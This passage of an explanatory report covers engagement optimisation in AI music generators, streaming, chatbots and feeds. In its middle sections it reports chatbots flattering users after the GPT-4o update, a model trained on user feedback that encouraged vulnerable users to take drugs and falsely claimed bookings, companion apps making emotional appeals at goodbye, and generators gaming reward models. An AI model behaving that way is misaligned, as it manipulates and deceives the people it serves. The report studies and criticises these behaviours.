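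The researchers then asked 14 people from a university computer science department to rate ten-second excerpts from 1 to 10, without saying which generator had produced them. The tuned generator's excerpts scored about 1.22 points higher on average. They had more notes, fewer pauses and more variation in loudness. The original generator sometimes left long gaps or produced silence, although the researchers excluded the silent clips from the ratings. At least some of the improvement probably came from correcting faults, which is easier than making good music hard to stop listening to.

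The reward model often gave the generator's excerpts higher scores than recordings by famous pianists, which Jonason and colleagues rightly treat as a limitation of the model. Its scores also depended on how the music was recorded. When they played the same set of pieces through different digital pianos, predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.3 to 6.6, a larger difference than listeners reported between the two generators.

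When the researchers trained for five times as long, and then also removed the penalty for moving away from the original generator, the predicted scores rose further but the pieces became much more alike. They didn't play these pieces to listeners, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed any one of them more. Someone who heard ten in a row would probably have noticed how similar they were.

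Companies now use preference training for full songs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an Alibaba system that generates songs up to five minutes long, with vocals, in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*. They collected people's preferences about musicality, the accuracy of the sung lyrics and how well songs matched the request, and trained a reward model for each. They then used two training methods in turn. They warn that the second, which adjusts the song directly to raise its score, is easier to "hack", meaning the generator can score well without improving the song.

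WanSong scored 5.49 out of 10 on Alibaba's own measure of musicality, and Suno's v5.5 scored 4.31. On two outside measures, WanSong did no better than Suno's older v5. Chen and colleagues say the outside measures were trained on too few songs to be reliable. They may be right, but a company's own measure is also the most likely to score songs the way its reward models do. None of these scores measures how often people would return to a song.

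### Choosing music from brain signals

Kondoh and colleagues at Keio University in Japan built playlists for each listener using earphones that record the brain's electrical activity (EEG). One model learned from each person's six songs which sounds went with high pleasure ratings. Another learned to tell from the EEG whether the person was listening to one of their own songs or somebody else's, and the team took a response classed as "own song" as a sign of pleasure.

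The first model then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. The researchers made four seven-song playlists, two from the top of the ranking and two from the bottom. For one top playlist and one bottom playlist, the system estimated the listener's pleasure from the EEG after every song and revised its ranking. The table gives the averages for the 20 people in the final analysis.

| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure, out of 100 |
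|---|---|---|
| Meant to please, with EEG updates | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Meant to please, without updates | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Meant to displease, without updates | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Meant to displease, with EEG updates | 4.9 | 49.2 |

The best playlist produced significantly more chills than the one designed to be bad, with more than twice as many. But it didn't significantly beat the pleasing playlist without EEG updates on chills or pleasure. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a real benefit. It shows that a personalised playlist can beat a deliberately bad one, which is a weak test, and leaves open whether the brain signals helped.

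The EEG model may also not have measured pleasure. People's own songs were familiar as well as enjoyable, so the model may have learned to detect recognition. Its 73.6 per cent accuracy on test data may also overstate its performance, because the researchers cut the recordings into four-second pieces that overlapped by half, then divided them at random between training and testing. Many test pieces would therefore have shared two seconds of recording with a piece used in training.

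The EEG model estimated more pleasure during the updated playlist than during the one without updates, as one would expect from a system that chooses songs to raise this estimate. The number of chills didn't clearly rise. All seven authors declare that they work for VIE, which makes the earphones.

*A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot study of software that generated simple new music from people's EEG as they listened. It estimated how happy or sad a person was and adjusted features such as tempo, pitch and harmony to match. Five people tried it, and the early results suggest that they could change the music by recalling emotional memories. The software matched the music to their mood and did not try to maximise their pleasure, so using it was closer to playing an instrument than to having their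 attention captured.

*From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* (Li and He, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to design artificial sounds. The sounds were unlike real speech or music but still activated the parts of the brain that respond most to one or the other. Li and He suggest that future systems could generate sounds for an individual and adapt them as the person's engagement changes. As with the images that excited monkeys' neurons, people may not want to hear a sound again just because it activates a region that responds most to music.

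### The claim to predict hits

A company that could predict hit songs from a few listeners' bodily responses could use those responses to guide a music generator. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, claimed to identify hits this way with 97 per cent accuracy. They played 24 recent songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had classed 13 of the songs as hits and 11 as flops. Software from the company Immersion Neuroscience converted the heart data into a score called immersion, which is supposed to reflect attention and emotion.

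A simple statistical model identified 69 per cent of the hits. Twenty-four songs were too few for machine learning, so the researchers used them to create an artificial dataset of 10,000 songs. They trained a more complex model on half of these and tested it on the other half, which produced the 97 per cent figure.

Princeton University's *predicting hits* explains the error. The original researchers should have set aside some real songs for testing before creating the artificial ones. Instead, they created more than 400 artificial entries for every real song and then split the data in half, so the test half contained entries closely related to those in the training half. Almost all of the model's accuracy came from a method that finds the most similar training entries, which makes it especially sensitive to this mistake. When the Princeton researchers corrected the error, the accuracy was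 little better than chance.

Other results in the original study look weak. Hits averaged 4.17 for immersion and flops 4.10, and immersion had essentially no correlation with how many times people streamed a song. Paul Zak, one of the researchers, co-founded Immersion Neuroscience. Scientific American reports that the study doesn't explain how the company's software turns heart data into immersion.

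In the study, liking was related to the number of streams among listeners who already knew the songs. Listeners who didn't know them gave hits and flops almost identical ratings, 4.49 and 4.48 out of 10. People may come to like a song because they keep hearing it, in which case first-time listeners' ratings won't predict which songs will become popular.

Chance and imitation also make hits hard to predict. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs from a website. They divided some of the participants into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but different songs became hits in different groups. If the same is true of the charts, even a perfect measure of each listener's response to a song would leave much of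 its success unexplained.

### What streaming already rewards

Streaming services favour some songs over others through their payments as well as their recommendations. Spotify pays for a play only once it has lasted 30 seconds, so a song's opening matters a great deal. Paul Lamere's 2014 analysis of Spotify data found that listeners skipped about a quarter of songs within five seconds and about a third within 30. Payment is also per play, whatever the song's length, so an hour of two-minute songs counts as 30 plays and an hour of six-minute songs as ten.

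Songs have changed in the direction these rules would favour. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction shrank from more than 20 seconds to about five. But Spotify only reached the United States in 2011, so it can't have caused most of this change. Radio stations had long wanted songs that caught listeners' attention quickly, and CDs and digital players had made skipping easier. Streaming strengthened this incentive, and human songwriters responded to it without generative systems.

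The same payments reward music that listeners barely notice. People leave playlists for sleep, study or dinner running for hours, and a quiet piano piece can earn as much per play as a song someone loves. In *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly reports that Spotify filled many of these playlists with inexpensive music from production companies, often under invented artist names. She says the aim was to lower the cost of music that listeners weren't paying much attention to. This problem differs from that of irresistible music, though both can produce long listening times.

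Cheap background music is an obvious use for AI, and the supply is already enormous. People were making about 7 million songs a day with Suno, according to investor documents that Billboard reported in November 2025. In April 2026, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 per cent of all new uploads. Even if all of these came from Suno, they would be about 1 per cent of its daily output, so most Suno songs probably never reach a streaming service, perhaps because people make them for fun or discard them.

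AI tracks account for a much smaller share of plays than of uploads. Deezer put them at 1 to 3 per cent of plays and said that 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, meaning that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. Real listening would then be about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays. This figure is lower than it would be if Deezer treated AI tracks like other music, because Deezer labels them and doesn't recommend them. It also excludes any AI music that Deezer fails to detect.

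Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, but that number covers all kinds of spam and doesn't measure what people play. Some AI music does find an audience. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music was made with AI, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025, though a monthly listener may have heard only one song, perhaps because it was on a playlist.

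### Music people cannot stop playing

Some people already play human-made songs hundreds of times. In a survey by Frederick Conrad and colleagues, 204 people described the song they were listening to most. Those who chose a happy song estimated that they had played it about 175 times on average, and those who chose a bittersweet one about 790 times. These are rough guesses, but they show that people can be very slow to tire of a song they are deeply attached to.

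People rarely seem to regret this kind of listening. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment wanted slightly more time on music apps. People often listen to music while doing something else, such as running or washing up, so an extra hour needn't displace anything. A generator could therefore make songs that people play constantly without causing overconsumption. The concern would be stronger if people avoided conversation to keep listening or stayed up late for the next song.

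No published experiment comes close to showing that a generator can do this. The tuned generators were better than their earlier versions, but the researchers didn't compare them with each listener's favourite songs. They also tested clips of ten to 30 seconds, too short to show whether listeners still like a chorus the third time they hear it. The Keio playlists lasted about ten minutes each and contained only existing songs made by people.

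A music service could run a much better test. For two months, it could mix songs generated for each subscriber with the best recommendations from its full catalogue, without saying which were which. It could then count how often people chose to replay each kind a week or a month later, and ask whether they wished they had listened less. If listeners returned to the generated songs more often than to the best human ones, and the gap grew as the service learned from them, that would be the first real sign of a musical superstimulus. If they only let the generated songs play on, without choosing to replay them, the songs would be serving as cheaper background music.

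## Chatbots tuned to keep people talking

A music service learns from skips and replays, while a chatbot company can learn from every message a user sends. The company can record whether users answer, how long they stay and whether they come back the next day, or ask them to rate a reply. It can then train a reward model to predict any of these, and use the predictions to choose replies or train the chatbot.

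User ratings and session length can favour different behaviour. A chatbot that settles a tax question in one message may get a thumbs-up after a very short session. If it ends every answer with an intriguing question, the session may be longer but the rating lower.

### The Chai experiment

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers were unusually open about training for retention, the share of users still active after a given time. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a small language model by current standards, and fine-tuned it on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

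They then took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. If n is the number of messages the user sent after a reply, the label was

y = 1 if n ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

With K set to 2, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. A reward model learned to predict these labels. The app then showed users the highest-scoring of four possible replies, a method called best-of-n selection. This let Chai change the chatbot's behaviour without retraining it.

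In live tests, selection lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 per cent. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company with more users, and therefore more data, would have an advantage. The researchers also ran a 30-day test of three reward models, each trained to predict something different.

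| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would normally still be active on day 30, the best version would keep about 13.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so avoiding bad replies may matter more for retention than lengthening each session. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a company that wants return visits has some reason to please its users.

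But Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and didn't ask whether users were glad they had spent the time. They came closest when they trained a reward model on star ratings. A model that predicted the top rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. Users had given 84 per cent of rated replies the top score, so the ratings were little help in identifying which replies were especially good.

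### The flattering ChatGPT update

A chatbot can also learn to please people too much even when nobody is trying to lengthen conversations. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

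OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by two points. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

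Before the launch, A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version of GPT‑4o, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the tests and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to block launches over such problems even when the tests look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

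The episode is mixed evidence that companies correct themselves. OpenAI reversed the change within days, even though users had appeared to like it, but it had made the change by trusting its metrics over its own staff. The episode also complicates the usual advice to optimise for satisfaction instead of engagement. A thumbs-up reflects satisfaction much more closely than watch time does, yet training on thumbs-ups helped to produce a worse chatbot.

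### Manipulating the users who reward it

A chatbot might also learn to flatter or mislead only the people who respond well to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations the users rated highly and away from those the users rated poorly.

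In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged them to give in while advising everyone else normally.

Such targeting is hard for a company to notice from the average rating, which barely changes. Suppose most users rate sensible advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.2, while the vulnerable 2 per cent rate sensible advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9. A chatbot that advises everyone sensibly scores 0.788 on average. One that encourages the vulnerable users and advises the rest sensibly scores 0.802. Training will favour the second chatbot, although the difference is only 0.014.

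The researchers' attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In a second setting, a chatbot with a faulty booking tool learned to tell customers falsely that it had booked their tickets. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking people out of booking. Adding ordinary safety training improved the therapy chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language but made little difference to its behaviour.

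Language models played all the users and were told what to reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. It does show that the problem can arise even if few of them would. A company that tested its chatbot only on typical users could therefore miss the problem, even if it tested many of them.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

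The best evidence on how people respond to this kind of chatbot over time comes from two British trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). One recruited 2,028 adults for four weeks, and the other recruited 1,506 different adults for a single session as a comparison. The trials tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship with its users could make people want it more while liking it less.

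They needed a way to make the same chatbot friendlier or colder by a controlled amount. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, to find another list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During each conversation, they changed the activations h at one layer of a Llama model to

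h + λv

The chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user when λ was 1, and was formal and impersonal when λ was −1. The researchers also used values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. They adjusted λ instead of giving the chatbot written instructions because users in tests could easily override such instructions by asking it to act more like a friend or a tool.

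The researchers randomly assigned each participant in the four-week trial to one of the five settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The table compares the two friendlier settings with the two colder ones on scales from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over the month, except for the last row, which was measured at the end.

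| What participants reported | Difference with the friendlier chatbots |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People preferred a moderately friendly chatbot. Engagement ratings, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a friendliness setting (λ) of about 0.5 and fell when the chatbot was friendlier. A company that kept increasing the friendliness would therefore cause its chatbot to lose some of its appeal, but one that tested each setting would find the most appealing one and stop there.

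The friendlier chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while the colder chatbots' ratings rose by 0.19. Developers often collect the ratings they use for training after a single conversation. A company that chose between the two this way would overestimate how much people would prefer the friendlier version a month later.

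People became sadder about the end of each week's conversations. This separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and somewhat faster with friendlier chatbots. People also felt less understood over time. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting growing without a matching growth in liking, as happens in some addictions.

That interpretation is slightly too strong. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with a single statement about feeling sad, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another. The increased interest in AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, because it concerns what people expect to do next.

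At the end, the researchers also gave people a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, and 44 per cent did. They were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as people in the other trial were after a single session. But people weren't clearly more likely to say goodbye to the friendlier chatbots than to the colder ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest.

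Averages could hide a minority who became dependent, so the researchers sorted participants by how their liking for the chatbot and their distress at parting from it had changed. For 23 per cent, liking fell while distress rose. They estimated that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one. The figure is one in 11 when a friendlier chatbot that discusses emotional topics is compared with a colder one that discusses politics. The pattern is a warning sign at most, since someone could show it after small changes in both ratings and have no trouble giving up the chatbot.

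### Effects on well-being

People were in a slightly better mood after talking to the friendlier chatbots, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded over the month. Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure based mainly on depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimate was zero, and the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is slightly less than the improvement people reported after leaving Facebook. Friendliness had no clear effect on loneliness or social connection either.

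People who talked about their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated government policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional-conversation group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more useful without doing direct damage. This is possible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the trials, and it isn't obvious why debating policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's mental health.

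The researchers paid participants to hold short conversations on weekdays for four weeks, so the trial can't show how long people would choose to talk to a friendly chatbot or whether they would overuse it. It measured only what they felt and intended. It included no children, and few people in a general sample are likely to resemble someone who spends hours each evening with an AI partner. Harm to friendships might also take longer than a month to appear. The researchers made the chatbot friendlier directly, so the trial doesn't show how friendly a company's chatbot would become if trained for engagement.

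The same team scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.3, not far below the setting that people found most appealing. Another language model did the scoring, and the list doesn't include the current generation of models. The trend fits the idea that training on short-term preferences makes chatbots friendlier, but developers might also have deliberately chosen a warmer style.

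### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Companion apps, which lawmakers have begun to regulate, are marketed for the friendliness that Kirk's team had to add. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies.

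| App | Farewells that met an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some chatbots said the user was leaving too soon or hinted that they had something to share. Others said they would suffer alone, and a few described grabbing the user by the arm. Such replies averaged 37.4 per cent across the first five apps. Flourish, a well-being app run by a company with a legally stated public purpose, had none.

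The audit doesn't show that any company trained its chatbots to do this. Chai had published its method for increasing retention, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Chatbots that play characters may also have picked up dramatic farewells from fiction. But a company that tests for engagement has little reason to remove these farewells if they keep people talking.

To test whether it works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five appeals. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective appeal, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", raised those averages to 98 seconds and 3.6 messages.

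The abstract's claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, since the most effective appeal added only about 82 seconds. Part of the difference also comes from ordinary conversational habits, because an unfinished sentence calls for a reply more than a polite goodbye does. The reasons people stayed are more worrying. Curiosity explained the effect of the most successful appeal, and anger led people to send more messages after all five, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of conversations that had continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even when the chatbot had described grabbing them.

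These tactics could hurt a company more than they help it. In a later experiment, people who encountered them felt more manipulated and said they were more likely to stop using the app. Clingy or coercive language did the most damage, so a company that learned from this would probably drop it and keep the curiosity hook.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Companies that sell AI companions can reasonably reply that many of their users are lonely and feel better for having someone to talk to. Someone alone late at night may have no better conversation available. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard.

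Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

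People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers didn't assign people to heavier use, so this result doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. Somebody whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Most participants used it very little, for an average of about five minutes a day.

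The randomised comparisons are more informative, and they don't support the simple view that a more engaging chatbot is more harmful. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, yet for a given amount of use, those with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent at the end. This comparison has a weakness too, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes any harm that came from the extra minutes.

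Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot were slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who could talk about anything, but in Kirk's British trial, emotional topics increased people's reliance on the chatbot. The researchers used different comparisons and measures, so both results could be right, though neither is strong enough to establish that personal conversations make people dependent.

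### Reports of addiction

Some users are sure they are addicted to chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. They identified three patterns: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot as a friend or partner, and asking one question after another for hours. Users described relapses and said their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives. Several cases involved sexual content.

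The researchers trace all three patterns to the "AI Genie" effect, their term for people being able to get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This resembles the concern about content generated for one person, except that the user does much of the steering by asking. It also suggests that general assistants are worth watching as well as role-play and companion apps, since a person can fall into the third pattern with an assistant that is just good at answering questions.

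The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the sample can't show how common these problems are. Shen and colleagues say their evidence establishes chatbot addiction as a distinct condition, which is more than it can support. As with Instagram, some of these users may be describing a strong habit rather than an addiction. Critics also say there is little evidence that chatbot use seriously impairs people's lives. The posts are still useful for learning what heavy users struggle with and what they have tried. For instance, they suggest that finding a substitute activity may help people hooked on role-play more than it helps others.

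### What most people use chatbots for

Most conversations with chatbots are practical. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers and outside economists reported that nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations involved practical guidance, finding information or writing, and only about 2 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet usually wants to finish quickly, so a chatbot that wasted their time would soon lose them to a rival.

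But a small share of messages can involve many people. In Kirk's survey of British adults, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the behaviour of these products matters even if few people think of them as companions.

Some developers say they don't want to maximise use. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it said that it doesn't optimise for time spent there. Anthropic says in its published principles that its Claude models should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, because people get something of value from them. The companies' own staff and critics can hold them to these commitments, but the commitments are hard for outsiders to check, and a company could keep them while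 still training on ratings that reward flattery.

Independent research could help, but AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and two were about addiction. A keyword search will miss some relevant work, such as studies of sycophancy that never mention addiction, and psychologists often publish elsewhere. Even so, the gap is large. One reason, Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest, is that a researcher can spot a dangerous instruction in a single reply, whereas dependence may show only across months of conversations, which companies hold and outsiders rarely see.

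## Changing the objective, the design and the law

A company that wanted its feed to stop rewarding compulsive use could change what the ranking system optimises for. It could also keep the ranking system and change the app's design, for example by switching off autoplay. Few companies have done much of either, and in 2026 American courts and European regulators put much more pressure on them to make such changes.

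### Ranking by survey answers

In 2021, the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow explained that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars.

Few viewers answer YouTube's surveys, so it can't simply rank videos by their average rating. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 20 of them fill in the survey. If 12 of the 20 rate it highly, the share of all viewers who liked it that much could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent.

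YouTube therefore trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Such a model learns from past surveys which kinds of viewer, video and behaviour tend to go with a high rating. It can estimate how someone would rate any video they might see next, and the ranking formula can include that estimate alongside predicted likes and replies. In the earlier example of two videos on X, the parking argument beat the chair restoration by 0.02 points. If the model gave the restoration video an 80 per cent chance of a high rating and the argument 40 per cent, a weight of 0.06 on that prediction would put the restoration video first.

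But the predicted rating is also a proxy. People who enjoyed a video may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. If 60 per cent of viewers are satisfied, and 3 per cent of satisfied viewers respond compared with 1 per cent of the rest, about 82 per cent of the answers will be positive. The model may also rely heavily on watch time, because the company has that data for every viewer, and so bring back the signal the survey was supposed to correct.

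Creators can learn what earns a high predicted rating, perhaps a tearful reunion in the last ten seconds, and a generator trained on the prediction could find such tricks much faster. YouTube checks its model against survey answers that it kept out of the training data. This catches ordinary errors, but not those that appear once people start making videos to suit the model. YouTube has to keep surveying viewers about the videos the new ranking promotes to find those errors.

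### Engagement lost and retention gained

Recommending what people say they want tends to lose some clicks. In experiments with nearly 6,500 people, published in 2023, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on the preferences they wished they had. The second kind got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and were more likely to think they had spent their time well.

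A company can afford this only if people keep coming back. In a 2024 review of non-engagement signals that grew out of a workshop with platform staff, Tom Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also found that adding quality signals or surveys about individual items can increase it further. User controls helped less because few people used them.

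In 2022, Meta's data scientists described a test in which some Facebook users received only the few notifications most likely to interest them. These users opened the app less at first, and a team that judged the test after two weeks would have abandoned it. After about a year, however, the users were using the app more than before.

Companies can avoid that mistake with a long-term holdout, which keeps a random group of users on the old system for months after everyone else has moved. The music service Pandora ran a similarly long experiment on advertising, varying the number of ads that nearly 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. Listeners who heard more ads spent less time on the service, and the effect was about three times as large at the end as after one month.

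Sometimes the lost engagement doesn't return soon enough to satisfy the company. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", then tested showing those posts less. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.

Retention is a better target than minutes, but it can be high whether people value a service or use it out of habit. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A company could therefore adopt survey-based ranking, see retention rise and still not know whether its users were better off.

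The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, organised by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, has produced the broadest independent test so far. Outside teams designed five ranking algorithms, and the organisers used a browser extension to apply them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of more than 9,000 Americans for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, by less than half a minute in each case. The organisers found no effect on well-being.

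This is encouraging because a company could make such changes and lose almost nothing. The benefits are less encouraging, but the teams were mainly trying to improve political and social outcomes, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so someone who mostly scrolled on a phone would have seen little difference.

### Adding places to stop

Changes to the app itself have had larger effects. In a 2025 study by Brennan Schaffner and colleagues, 76 American Netflix users watched with or without autoplay. Those who turned it off had shorter sessions and watched about 20 minutes less a day. The programmes were the same, and anyone who wanted the next episode could still press a button.

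Ulrik Lyngs and colleagues (2020) gave university students browser extensions that either hid Facebook's news feed or reminded them what they had come to do. Both reduced time on the site. Some students found the reminders annoying, and some of those without a news feed worried about missing out.

A delay before an app opens can also reduce use. The app One Sec makes people wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open the app they chose. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks and found that they gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app. By the sixth week, they also tried to open the apps 37 per cent less often than in the first. In a further experiment, the option to back out had the largest effect, and a message asking people to reflect had little effect.

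One Sec's users had installed it because they wanted to cut down, and most people never install such an app. A company can reach the rest by setting a limit by default, but the effect then depends heavily on what happens when someone reaches it. In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute default for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, TikTok's tests found that the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, limits that people set for themselves and couldn't change until the next day reduced use by 16 per cent.

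Optional tools are even less effective. Insights' *Meta Faces Sweeping Changes to Instagram and Facebook* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, acknowledged in court that only a small percentage of teenagers used the app's "Take a Break" reminders before they became a default in 2024.

Most of the features companies have adopted voluntarily are easy to ignore. Netflix lets users switch off autoplay, and ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. Bluesky goes further by letting people choose among feeds built by other users. Companies have been much less willing to give up endless scroll, probably because it affects everyone who doesn't change a setting.

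### American courts

Lawsuits have also targeted autoplay and endless scroll, partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. As DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* explains, the American states therefore sued Meta over its own product design and what it had told the public.

The first case brought by an individual to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google the rest. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

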